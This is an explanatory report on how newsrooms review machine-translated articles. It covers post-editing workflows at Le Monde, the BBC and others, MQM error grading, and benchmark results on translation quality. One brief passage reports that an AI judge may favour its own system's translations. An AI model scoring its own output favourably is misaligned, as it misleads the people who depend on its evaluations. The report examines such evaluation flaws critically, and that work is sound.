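# Human Review of Machine-Translated News and the Errors It Misses

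## Machine translation, post-editing and the kinds of error

Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated translation system or a general language model. Many news organisations now use it to translate articles, generally under human oversight, according to *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a research briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). That oversight usually takes the form of post-editing, which means correcting the machine's draft by hand instead of translating the article from scratch. How well post-editing protects against errors depends on which texts the reviewer reads, because some errors are obvious from the translation alone and others show up only when it is compared with the source text, the article in its original language.

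### Translation in the newsroom before AI

News work involved translation long before computers. Poirier and Roy (2023), in *L'outil Ultrad de La Presse Canadienne*, note that European newspapers from the seventeenth century to the end of the nineteenth filled much of their space with articles translated from papers in neighbouring countries. The telegraph later concentrated this work in news agencies, which gather reports and sell them to many outlets. By 1840 Balzac was remarking that the Paris papers paid a monthly sum to Havas, the forerunner of Agence France-Presse, and no longer had to translate the foreign press themselves. The Canadian Press, founded in 1917, opened a French service in 1951 but hired its first French-speaking journalist only in 1959; until then the service mostly translated English copy. Some scholars call news agencies translation agencies, but Poirier and Roy think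 that too strong, since gathering and verifying news remain the agencies' main business.

Few of the people who do this translating trained for it. In *‘It’s like talking about how I use a pencil’*, Nurminen and Havumetsä place journalists among "paraprofessional" translators, people who translate as part of a paid job that is not translation. These translators may know the subject far better than a hired translator would, but they may lack the professional reviser's habit of checking the translation against the original line by line.

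### From source text to publication

In 2018, The Canadian Press built a translation tool called Ultrad for its French-language side, La Presse Canadienne. Poirier and Roy describe the process as it stood in 2022. A reporter writes the article in English, with access to notes, documents and perhaps the people involved. Ultrad then sends the text to Google Translate and adjusts the output to fit the agency's style. This step uses only the words of the article.

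A French-speaking journalist then post-edits the draft. Ultrad's screen has two panels, each of which can show the English original, the machine's French or the edited French. Comparing versions is easier at this stage than at any other, but it is not required. A journalist can read the French alone and open the English only when a phrase looks odd.

Another journalist, on the agency's desk, revises the French before it goes out on the wire to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, whose own editors may change it again. Up to four French versions of one article can therefore exist, and only the first is unedited software output. Each later editor is also further removed from the English original. The desk editor works for the same agency and could look it up, but is preparing a French story on deadline. An editor at a client newspaper receives a French dispatch from a trusted supplier and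 may not know that it began in English, and readers see only the published version.

Checking a translation can mean two different activities. Bilingual review means comparing the translation with the source text. Target-only review means reading only the translation, in the language the article was translated into (the target language). Professional translators make the same distinction with less helpful terms. ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), a vocabulary from the international standards body, uses "revision" for the bilingual check and "review" for the monolingual one. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of terms for translation quality, counts a review as monolingual whatever languages the reviewer knows. An editor with perfect English who reads only the French translation of an English article is therefore doing target-only review.

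Commercial translation treats the comparison of a translation with its original as a separate step, called revision. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the general standard for translation companies, places it after the translator's own check and before review, proofreading and release. In the agency's process, the post-editor may be the only person who compares the two texts. Since they also produce the French text, they are partly checking their own work.

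Post-editing also has levels. Light post-editing aims at a text that people can understand and use, while full post-editing aims at the quality of a human translation. ISO's *Translation services* (2017), the standard specific to post-editing, covers full post-editing, and Poirier and Roy classify the work at La Presse Canadienne as full post-editing too. ATC, the British trade association for translation companies, reports that the standard's forthcoming successor keeps both levels but bases the choice between them on the customer's requirements. The draft, DIN's *Translation services* (2026), replaces "machine translation" in the title with "non-human translation". DIN, the German standards body, lists the public comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

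### Two kinds of software

The broader title suits a market that now uses two kinds of translation software. One kind, the dedicated neural system, learns from very large collections of sentences paired with their translations. It encodes a new sentence as numbers, then generates the translation piece by piece, with each piece depending on the source sentence and the words already generated. Such systems have commonly handled one sentence at a time, which leaves them little context for determining who "she" refers to or which sense of a word fits the article.

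A general language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing in many languages, then trained further to follow instructions. Translation is one of its many uses. The user can supply the whole article along with a style guide, a list of preferred terms or a request to shorten the piece. This flexibility makes the translation harder to check. CNTI points out that the output varies with the wording of the instruction. When a model translates and shortens in one step, a missing sentence may be an error or a cut the user asked for.

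The boundary between dedicated translation systems and language models has blurred. Nurminen and Havumetsä report that Google and DeepL, the makers of two widely used translation tools, announced in mid-2024 that they were building language models into them. For review, the differences between the two kinds of system matter less than the fact that both generate text that is probable given their training, so a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a right one.

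### Accuracy errors and fluency errors

The most widely used scheme for classifying translation errors is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. It began in 2014 in a project funded by the European Union, and the main annual competition for machine translation systems has used it for human evaluation since 2021. Its categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. Accuracy and fluency matter most here.

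An accuracy error is a difference in meaning between the translation and the source text. A fluency error is wrong or unnatural language in the translation, whatever the source means. The 2018 list of error types from the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group, hosted by the web standards consortium W3C, separates the two by what an assessor needs. Judging accuracy requires comparing the translation with its source, but anyone competent in the language can judge fluency without knowing that the text is a translation.

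Omissions, where the translation leaves out content from the source text, and additions, where it includes content the source lacks, are accuracy errors. A reviewer who reads only the translation can miss both. If "allegedly" drops out of a sentence about a theft, the sentence still reads normally. A calque is a word-for-word copy of a foreign expression that is wrong or odd in the target language. CNTI gives the example of "street food" translated into the Kiswahili for "food of the road". A reader with a good feel for Kiswahili may catch that without seeing the English. Other calques produce a phrase that looks ordinary but means something else, and those are accuracy errors too.

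Journalists use "accuracy" to mean getting the facts right, but in MQM it means only correspondence with the source text (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024, *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*). A faithful translation of a false claim therefore contains no accuracy error. MQM also allows departures from the source that the instructions for the job authorise. News editors routinely add a location or a line of background for a new audience, and these additions are not accuracy errors if the instructions allow them.

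### Grading severity

MQM also grades each error by its effect on the usefulness of the text. Lommel and colleagues describe four levels with default penalty weights:

| Severity | Meaning | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on understanding, reliability or use | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect, such as a significant change of meaning, or an error in a prominent place | 5 |
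| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

To score a text, an evaluator multiplies the number of errors at each level by the weight for that level, adds up the results and divides by the number of words. Users can also give some error types extra weight, for instance accuracy over style in legal texts. Suppose a 500-word article contains three minor fluency errors and one major accuracy error. The penalty is 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 points, or 16 per thousand words. In one of the example settings in Lommel and colleagues, a text fails if it scores above 10 points per thousand words, so this article would fail. Without the accuracy error, it would score 6 and pass.

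These numbers are less firm than they look. The limit of 10 is only an illustration, and the same paper gives hypothetical limits of 5 points for a buyer of legal translation and 28 for a technical help forum. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, notes that the same error may be critical in one project and minor in another. Trained linguists also disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language, not to poor training. They recommend a sample of more than 200 sentences, about 3,400 words, for a stable rating. Most news stories are much shorter, so a score for a single article is weak evidence about the system that translated it.

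### A worked example: who refused bail?

A sentence from an English dispatch, which Poirier and Roy found in their study of Ultrad, shows how the type of review determines which errors a checker can catch. It reports that a woman named Lich "was arrested Feb. 17 and initially denied bail", and that the decision was reversed on 7 March after a review. In English, "was" applies to both verbs, so the sentence means that she was arrested and that a court denied her bail. The software treated "denied" as an active verb with Lich as its subject and produced *a d'abord refusé la mise en liberté sous caution*, which can only mean that Lich herself turned down release on bail.

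An editor who reads the French without opening the English may miss the mistranslation, because the clause is grammatical and the event is plausible, since defendants do sometimes reject the conditions of release. A slow reader might notice that it would be strange for a review to overturn a suspect's own choice. The draft also has the masculine *arrêté* where a woman needs *arrêtée*, a fluency error that anyone who knows Lich is a woman can spot. An editor in a hurry might well correct the participle, add the "Mme" that the agency's style requires and send the story on with the court's decision still attributed to the suspect.

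Bilingual review should catch this error, because comparing the two verbs raises the question of who refused, and the answer is clear from the English. A reviewer may still miss it, since someone who has read the French first may carry its meaning over to the English and read past "denied bail". Poirier and Roy discuss a related effect called priming, in which the machine's draft draws the editor's final wording closer to its own. In this case the post-editor did correct the sentence, writing that Lich's application for bail had been rejected. The corrected version also places the arrest in Ottawa, which the English sentence does not mention. Strictly, that is an addition, but in a newsroom it is ordinary editing.

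The severity of the original error is debatable. It reverses who did what in a legal proceeding, so it is at least major, but an editor worried about a named person's reputation could call it critical. If it were the only error in a 500-word article, then under the example settings above it would score 10 points per thousand words as a major error and narrowly pass. As a critical error it would score 50 and fail.

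### Terms for measuring review

The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that a reviewer finds and corrects. Errors that remain after review are called residual errors. If a draft contains 20 errors and the reviewer corrects 15, the catch rate is 75 per cent and five residual errors remain. An article can have fewer residual errors even when the catch rate is lower. If a better system leaves four errors and the reviewer corrects two, the catch rate is only 50 per cent, but just two errors remain. To calculate a catch rate, someone must independently establish how many errors the draft contained, because this cannot be determined from a newsroom's list of published corrections.

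Automation complacency is checking a system's output less closely because it is usually right. An editor is complacent if, after seeing forty clean drafts, they skim the next one without opening the English original. Automation bias is accepting a system's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when an editor has the English sentence about Lich on the screen and keeps the French version anyway. The remedies may differ, since the complacent editor has not looked at the evidence, while the biased editor has looked at it and given it too little weight.

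Quality estimation software predicts where or how badly a translation is wrong without a correct version to compare it with. A newsroom could use it to send the riskiest passages to a bilingual editor, who would then depend on this software to flag the translation system's errors.

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. A newsroom has a modest version of this problem when it translates more copy than its bilingual editors can compare line by line. The main difficulty is quantity, because a competent bilingual editor with enough time could settle most of the questions that a news translation raises.

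## How newsrooms say they translate and check

Newsrooms that talk publicly about machine translation usually promise that a person approves every article before publication. They say less about whether that person reads the source text, which largely determines whether they can catch an omission or a reversed meaning. Le Monde has described its process in the most detail, and the BBC and two other French newspapers have given shorter accounts. Almost all of this information comes from the people in charge of the work, so it is good evidence of how they intend the checking to happen but weaker evidence of what editors do on a busy day.

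### Le Monde in English

Le Monde opened its English edition in April 2022, with articles translated from its French site. In *Le Monde in English* (2023), an article by the digital publishing company Twipe, project manager Arnaud Aubron said that translating by hand on such a scale would probably have been impossible. The newspaper used DeepL for the first draft and customised it for house style, such as the spelling of names. A translator then corrected the draft, and a Le Monde journalist reviewed the result. By the end of 2023, about 30 long articles a day were going through this process.

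Le Monde expected one round of human editing to be enough, but Twipe reports that the newspaper added a second to maintain the standard of English its readers expected. The change came early, since one of the copy editors mentioned in Tocqueville 21's *French News in English* (2022), an interview published about a month after the launch, that both translators and an in-house team were polishing the text. Because the stated reason was the quality of the English, the added round is weak evidence about how many accuracy errors a single reviewer missed.

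Aubron also gave a commercial reason for the checking. He told The Audiencers, a trade site for publishers, that the translations had to be "perfect" because readers pay for the edition. By contrast, he said, the Spanish newspaper El País and the Swiss title 20 Minuten published AI translations without a human check, on free sites funded by advertising. That was a competitor's description in 2022, and either paper may work differently now.

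Camus (2022), the edition's editor-in-chief, described how the work was divided in the first months. Translation agencies received the machine drafts and returned corrected versions within a few hours or a few days, depending on urgency. Five copy editors, all native English speakers, then looked for mistranslations and for French phrasing carried over into English. They also wrote headlines and added context for foreign readers. One of the agencies, Lionbridge, said it could deliver within six hours, according to MultiLingual's *Lionbridge and Le Monde partner up to offer English news service*.

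Camus told The Linguist (2022), a magazine for language professionals, that the in-house team occasionally worked directly from the machine draft when it needed a story out within one or two hours. Those stories got one human pass instead of two. Later accounts of the edition do not mention this exception, so it is unclear whether the team still does this.

Two years after the launch, Aubron told Tobitt (2024), in *Le Monde's Olympian effort to attract more English-language subscribers*, that the team still had to find "the right balance" in how many times people read an article after the AI had translated it. At the time, ten translators at an American agency corrected the drafts, and eight journalists at Le Monde checked them again.

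Accounts from 2026 differ on whether outside translators still work on Le Monde in English. Carzon's *Profitable by 2026*, which draws on an interview with Aubron, reports that the edition became profitable partly by dropping its translation agency. Each article is still machine-translated, proofread and edited by a native English-speaking journalist. The Audiencers' *Inside Le Monde in English*, a summary of a talk by Aubron, describes the human work as editing and selection by journalists and doesn't mention translators. But in The Connexion's *How Le Monde in English finally broke even with AI and subscriptions*, published in August 2026, Camus says professional translators post-edit the draft before Le Monde's editors proofread it.

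Le Monde has probably stopped using the agency, and the translators now work for it directly. The Connexion describes the edition's ten staff as "journalists and translators", which fits this explanation. But it does not say who employs the post-editors, and some could be freelancers. Carzon and Camus do agree that machine translation is followed by two steps done by people.

Camus says Le Monde has replaced DeepL with a version of ChatGPT designed for its content but kept the same process. General language models can rephrase or condense as they translate, so the translations that go through the two checks may now contain a different mix of errors.

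Le Monde's final editors are well placed to check meaning. Camus says all of them are bilingual, and all except Camus are native English speakers. *French newspaper grows international audience*, an account by the Google News Initiative, which helped plan the launch, says editors check the translation for accuracy. That could mean comparing every sentence with the French or consulting the French only when something looks wrong. Camus calls this last step proofreading, which suggests the second. A full comparison is more likely during post-editing, since translators correcting a machine draft normally work with the original alongside.

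Staffing figures give a rough idea of the time available. In 2022 Aubron told The Audiencers that 30 to 40 articles a day were suitable for translation and that four or five people worked on the edition in-house each day. If all of them edited, each would have handled six to ten articles, or 48 to 80 minutes per article in an eight-hour day. The editors probably had less time, because the team also chose stories and ran social media accounts. That is enough time to compare a short report line by line, but it makes doing the same for a long feature much harder.

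These figures are approximate, and Le Monde's public numbers do not always agree. Google puts the share of French articles that the edition translates at 34 per cent, the summary of Aubron's 2026 talk puts it at 30, and Tobitt and The Connexion both give about half. A newsroom can easily count the articles it translates, so this disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the same accounts' descriptions of how closely editors check.

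### The BBC's new language services

The BBC uses machine translation to run small services in languages where it has no large newsroom. It launched BBC News Polska in 2025 as a 12-month pilot. Tobitt reports in *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation* that four native Polish speakers lead the selection and adaptation of existing BBC journalism. Their software, which the BBC adapted from a European Broadcasting Union tool, combines DeepL with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The BBC said at launch that it would use AI to translate text but not video.

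Besides correcting translations, the team can add Polish data or a Polish expert to a story. Original reporting and regional analysis were also promised, according to BBC coverage of the launch. An editor who adapts a story has to understand the English well, so they probably compare at least some of the translation with the source text. They have less reason to do so when the story is only translated.

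Fiona Crack, then deputy global director of BBC News, told Tobitt that nothing goes out that "hasn't been seen and okayed by journalists". This commits the BBC to at least one human approval, but leaves open whether the journalist who edits a translation can also approve it, and whether approval includes reading the English. Crack said that in earlier trials at the BBC's Spanish, Portuguese and French services, an internal system helped journalists produce a first draft, which a native speaker then improved. Her examples of improvements were grammar and syntax, which suggests that the native speaker may have been checking for fluency rather than accuracy.

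The BBC has also tried to measure the quality of the drafts. *BBC Machine Translation*, by Slator, a company that covers the language industry, describes an experiment in which BBC News Labs, the broadcaster's innovation team, compared human ratings of translations with automatic scores. The evaluators did not always agree with each other. Machine translation cut delivery time by about a third, especially between closely related languages.

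In 2026 the BBC extended the model to Hungarian and Romanian, with websites due to open on 16 and 23 June. It promises "human oversight of all AI-assisted content" in its announcement, carried by the broadcasters' association AIB as *BBC World Service to launch Hungarian and Romanian services* (2026). This is vaguer than Crack's earlier wording, since oversight could include checking only samples. By then BBC News Polska was reaching an average of 808,000 people a week. Crack had hoped the same cluster could support two or three more languages. The new services can share software, management and English stories with the Polish team, but each needs its own reviewers who know the language.

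### Other arrangements

Les Echos, a French financial daily, launched an English edition in 2026. The Connexion describes the newspaper's process as a "double-editing system" that combines ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude, followed by proofreading by English-speaking journalists. How much Claude helps depends on its instructions, which The Connexion's account does not include. If Claude receives both the French and the English, it can look for differences in meaning. If it only polishes the English, it could make a mistranslation smoother and therefore harder for the proofreader to notice.

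Le Figaro started its English edition in 2025 without an in-house English team. It outsources the work to Worldcrunch, a Paris company that produces English versions of international journalism. Worldcrunch's editors may have more practice with translation than most newspaper staff, but they have less direct access to the article's reporter, who could quickly clarify an ambiguous sentence.

Other organisations have published a general rule. *AI Best Practices* (2025), from France Médias Monde, the public broadcaster behind France 24 and Radio France Internationale, sets out the sequence "Human > Machine > Human", in which a person decides to use the tool and a person validates the result. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication and that the BBC requires human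 review when AI helps with translation. Poirier and Roy note that journalists at The Canadian Press revise every translation by Ultrad before publication. Such rules make someone responsible for the text but do not specify what that person should compare it with. Le Journal du Net, a French business site, promises less, describing its English edition only as "translated into English with AI".

| Newsroom | Machine translation | Human passes | Human reviewers | Comparison with the source text |
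|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Monde in English, 2026 | Customised ChatGPT | Two | Professional translators, then bilingual editors | Likely in post-editing; extent unclear in the final edit |
| Le Monde in English, urgent stories, 2022 | DeepL | One | In-house team | Possible; extent unclear |
| BBC News Polska | DeepL, through an adapted broadcasters' tool | At least one | Polish-speaking journalists | Not specified |
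| BBC Hungarian and Romanian services | AI translation, product not named | "Human oversight" | Editorial teams for each service | Not specified |
| Les Echos | ChatGPT and Claude | At least one | English-speaking journalists | Not specified |
| Le Figaro | AI, product not named | Not specified | Worldcrunch | Not specified |

All the services in the table work between large, well-documented languages. Newsrooms that publish in smaller languages often rely on worse machine drafts. CNTI cites an interview study in South Africa, where mainly the larger newsrooms have adopted AI tools. Public media there use the tools for published translations because they must serve speakers of several official languages. The Paraguayan outlet El Surti is working on an earlier stage of the problem by building a collection of Guaraní text and tools with its community.

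A Finnish journalist in the study by Nurminen and Havumetsä described a third approach, in which the newsroom sometimes used a rough machine translation of an interview to choose the important passages, then sent those to a professional translator. A person therefore translated the published words, but the newsroom could still miss an important passage if the machine had translated it badly. The same journalist called machine translation from Somali "practically useless".

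### How Finnish journalists check

The closest look at what individual journalists do comes from Nurminen and Havumetsä, who surveyed 68 journalists in Finland in April and May 2024 and interviewed ten, one in October 2023 and the rest in June 2024. Of the 68, 62 used machine translation at work, and about a third of those used it at least a few times a week. They used it most often for background reading and following foreign media, but translating text or speech for a news item was also common. They were mostly drawing on foreign material for their own stories, whereas Le Monde republishes whole articles.

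In the survey, 72 per cent of respondents said they could write a news item based on machine-translated text only if they had a good or fairly good command of the source language. Another 18 per cent would not write such an item at all. Ninety per cent agreed somewhat or strongly that machine translation may distort the meaning of the original.

Respondents used machine translation somewhat more widely than this rule suggests. Most machine translation involved English, which every respondent could read, and Swedish, which 78 per cent could. For each of the other main languages, more people had used machine translation than said they could read background material in that language. Some of this use may have been for research that never reached a story. Interviewees also differed on how well they needed to know a language to judge a translation, and some felt able to judge one from Italian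 because they knew some French or Spanish. That much knowledge may be enough to notice a missing sentence or a wrong number, but it may not be enough to notice when a translation says a suspect refused bail and the original says a court did.

When journalists doubted a translation, some tried a second translation tool or translated the text into more than one language. Others used a dictionary, asked a colleague who knew the language, or looked for another source that supported the information. Several translated into English instead of Finnish because they considered the English output better.

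These checks vary in strength. A colleague who reads the source language can do a proper bilingual review. Two translation tools may have learned from similar material and make the same mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the translation is correct. Disagreement between them shows which passages to check. Another news report can confirm that an event took place, but not that a translated quotation matches what the speaker said.

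Journalists also used machine translation to check human translations. One journalist listened to recordings of Swedish interviews and typed them up directly in Finnish, then used the software to check difficult passages. Journalists also used it to check an interpreter's version of an interview. Some used it to translate the finished Finnish story back into the interviewee's language so that the interviewee could check their quotations, as Finnish press guidelines require. The interviewee knows what they meant to say, but the second translation can introduce its own errors.

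How thoroughly journalists checked a translation depended on the story. Under a tight deadline, some would accept a small risk if the uncertain passage was a minor part of the article. They also worried less about light news, where an error would do little harm and they could correct it online. One interviewee would drop a story if an important sentence remained unclear. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but a light story can still contain a damaging error about a named person.

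The survey did not ask whether journalists edited machine translations before publication. In the interviews, one journalist said that Google Translate's text never goes directly into a news item. Another described a habit of having ChatGPT translate and edit Reuters scripts in one step, which is riskier because errors are harder to tell from edits.

Nurminen and Havumetsä warn against generalising from their results. The sample is small and comes from one country, and the participants were volunteers, who may think about translation more than their colleagues do. None of the ten interviewees worked for a news agency. The results may also be out of date, since 98 per cent of the users named traditional tools such as Google Translate or DeepL among those they used most, and 10 per cent named the translation function of a language model. The study is therefore a better guide to the range of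 checks journalists use than to how common each one is today.

### The strain on reviewers

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), the journalist and consultant Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries about AI in general. Almost all the newsrooms still treated human oversight as their main safeguard, but several people said it was becoming harder to maintain.

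Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, said that staff now go over AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb" and that this is causing fatigue. Scroll has therefore limited how much of this copy staff have to review. None of the other newsrooms discussed here reports such a limit. The limit protects reviewers' attention, but it also means that generating more copy with AI does not automatically lead to publishing more. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said that the work of supervising AI falls on middle managers whose days are already full.

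People don't always check the evidence available to them. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television said it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets", the passages an AI tool provides to support its answer. Translation editors face the same temptation not to open the source text, even when it is one click away.

Some errors escape even a careful reader of both texts. Finnish, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation into English often has to choose, and a single "he" may look reasonable. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that nobody can tell from one text whether a system favours male pronouns, but that the pattern becomes visible across 10,000. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens also recommends that people check output in bulk as well as item by item. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*,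 which draws on three studies covering 97 policies, finds that the policies rarely if ever give practical guidance on tools from outside suppliers. It also warns that non-experts may struggle to detect bias in translations.

Sharma's interviews identify problems that managers have encountered, but they do not measure how tired reviewers are or how many errors get through as a result. Most of the comments concern AI-assisted work in general.

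### Missing error rates

None of the newsroom accounts discussed here gives a catch rate or a residual error rate. The BBC News Labs experiment rated translations, but a score for the draft cannot show how much a reviewer improves it. Aubron told The Audiencers that a satisfaction survey of the English edition drew very good feedback, which is better evidence of fluency than of accuracy.

Newsrooms tend to measure efficiency rather than the share of translation errors their reviewers catch. A survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, cited in the Reuters Institute article, found that efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42 per cent reporting time saved. Time is easy to record, whereas measuring the catch rate requires saved machine drafts and an independent bilingual assessor. CNTI says research has not settled what level of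 accuracy is good enough for journalism, and considers this ultimately a value judgement.

Self-reports cannot show how many errors a newsroom's review misses, because editors cannot report errors they never noticed. A manager may also know that someone approved an article without knowing whether that person opened the original. The number of human passes is a poor basis for ranking these workflows, because one editor who compares a translation with its source text may remove more accuracy errors than two who read only the translation.

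## How many errors the machine leaves for the reviewer

Newsrooms do not publish error rates for their machine drafts, so the best evidence of what reaches a reviewer comes from translation tests. The best systems now score about as well as professional translators between major languages, but they still make mistakes. A recent test by the Chinese technology company Tencent found a mistranslation in almost a third of its newest model's outputs. None of these tests measures how many serious errors an ordinary news article contains, though some allow a rough estimate.

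### How researchers score a translation

The main annual test is a competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Developers submit translations of texts their systems have not seen before. WMT (2026) describes the competition as the successor to its news translation task. The texts now include speech and social media posts as well as news.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the human ratings in 2025 used Error Span Annotation (ESA). A professional annotator compares the translation with the source text, highlights each error, marks it as minor or major and gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Annotators do not record the type of error, as they do in MQM, so the results do not show whether an error was a wrong name or an awkward phrase.

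Raters also disagree about how good a translation is. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) asked ten annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points out of 100.

Automatic metrics are cheaper and more consistent. Some compare the output with a human translation, while quality estimation compares it only with the source text. Researchers increasingly use language models as judges. When Tencent's AI judges scored a translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged about 3 points. But when they chose the better of two translations, their choices matched the experts' only 60 per cent of the time. The annotators averaged 55 per cent, and guessing would give about 50.

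Metrics can also miss errors that no human reader would. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used two metrics to pick the best machine translation of each of 3,277 documents. For about 145 documents, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, usually fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. At WMT25, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems.

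An AI judge may favour its own translations too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of Tencent's two judges, and its reasoning mode earned the highest average score for general translation. When an OpenAI model did the judging, three other systems scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### How close machines are to human translators

In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity on Chinese–English news, meaning that raters scored its sentences about as highly as professional translations. Other researchers repeated the comparison that year but showed raters whole documents, and the raters preferred the human translations. Raters who see only single sentences can't detect some errors, such as a name that changes halfway through an article.

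*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) confirmed that professional translators could tell human and machine translations apart. Expert ratings of news translations from 2020 still showed a clear gap between the two. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists these ratings on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. For English to German, the best human translation scored 0.75 and the best machine translation 2.02. For Chinese to English, the scores were 3.43 and 5.03.

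Since then the gap has closed for many language pairs, although Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) cautioned in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that machine translation was not solved yet. At WMT25, which used deliberately harder texts, human translations reached the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

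These results do not mean that machines had overtaken the best human translators. Different agencies supplied the human translations, and their quality probably varied. The human translation finished in the fourth group for Serbian and the third for Russian and Czech, but it was alone in the top group for Japanese and Icelandic.

The news part of the test also differs from everyday reporting. For English, the organisers used only opinion pieces, because these tend to have a more complex and literary style than reports of events, and kept the 14 articles that software predicted would be hardest to translate. The systems may do better on routine reports, but opinion pieces may contain fewer of the figures and attributed statements where translation errors can do the most damage.

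The choice of software also affects how many errors reach the reviewer. Dranch (2025), a co-author of the findings, writes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. This slightly overstates the result, since one anonymous online service ranked third or fourth for Serbian, ahead of many language models. The results still suggest that Le Monde's move from DeepL to ChatGPT gave its editors better drafts.

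Papers by participants in the 2026 competition show how much systems still differ. Kanojia and colleagues entered translations chosen from the output of seven models. Human raters scored these level with the strongest entries where the team had kept a leading model's output, but up to 17 points lower where it had not. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, describes the 2026 texts as significantly harder than an expanded version of the 2024 test, which it says the best systems have mostly "solved".

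Comparing machines with people is becoming harder, because WMT encouraged translators to post-edit machine drafts for its 2026 human versions and planned to have no human versions for many languages. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the entries with an AI judge, which favoured post-edited translations over human translations written from scratch. This may mean that correcting a good draft produces a more polished translation than starting afresh, which would support the way newsrooms work. But Kim, Park and Kim point out that the judge may simply favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source text, as post-edited ones tend to.

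### Differences between languages

Translation systems learn from existing text, so they tend to be weaker in languages with less of it. At WMT25, human raters scored the human translation into Icelandic 20 points higher than the best machine translation. Kanojia and colleagues found that the highest-rated translation of each passage in that year's data averaged 98.9 out of 100 for English to Chinese but 83.4 for English to Icelandic.

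Tencent's tests suggest that the gap is now small for the strongest models but still large for cheaper ones. The table shows average scores from Tencent's AI judges. The first two columns of results are for translation into or out of English.

| System | 33 better-resourced languages | 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning mode | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
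| Hy-MT3, largest version | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model | 88.3 | 68.4 | 31.9 |

A newsroom that translates into a smaller language therefore has more to gain from a leading model. The narrow gap in the top row may be inaccurate, however, because AI judges can be unreliable in these languages. At WMT25 they gave the Icelandic human translation one of the lowest scores of any human translation, even though human raters placed it far ahead of every machine. The organisers did not use AI judges to check the human translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had shown that the metrics worked for those languages.

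### Errors per text

Rankings of translation systems don't measure how many errors a reviewer should expect. Tencent comes closest to measuring this, with 5,000 samples of real-world text divided equally among ten subjects, including politics, finance and sport. Its AI judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8 per cent of the new model's outputs, an omission or addition in 5.5 per cent, and no fault in 40.6 per cent.

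The previous version, also from 2026, had mistranslations in 56 per cent of its outputs and omissions or additions in 21.2 per cent. Omissions have thus fallen much faster than mistranslations. That especially helps reviewers who read only the translation, but many mistranslations remain.

Tencent gives this breakdown only for its own models. On the same texts, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.5 and Hy-MT3 scored 91.3, so GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate is unlikely to be far lower. The percentages in the breakdown are shares of text samples, so they cannot be converted directly into errors per article. Some of the errors may also be matters of taste that an editor would leave alone.

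In October 2026 Intento, a company that sells customised translation systems, published a benchmark of 229 translation products and set-ups in 100 languages (Intento, 2026). Voss (2026) reports in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that language models had a median of 31 errors per 1,000 words in this benchmark, compared with 58 for older translation systems.

Voss says the figure of 31 is "weighted by severity", so it is closer to a penalty score than a count of errors. With the MQM weights of one point for a minor error and five for a major one, 31 points could mean 31 minor errors, or six major errors and one minor. Intento may use different weights. If its weights are similar, a typical 500-word draft would have about 15 penalty points, equal to 15 minor errors or three major ones, and would fail the earlier example limit of 10 points per thousand words. The benchmark's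 100 languages probably include many that are harder to translate than French or Polish, so drafts at Le Monde or the BBC may well be better than this.

Intento's commercial interest matters most in its comparison of standard and customised systems. According to the announcement of its 2025 report, standard systems averaged 10 to 15 errors per text, while systems customised for a client had at most two. The announcement gives the reduction as 80 per cent or more, but Intento's website gives 60 to 90 per cent. The human evaluation behind these figures covered only seven texts in 11 language pairs. Customisation plausibly removes many errors of terminology and house style, but there is less reason to expect a glossary to stop a system from reporting that a suspect refused bail when a court denied it.

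### Hallucination rates

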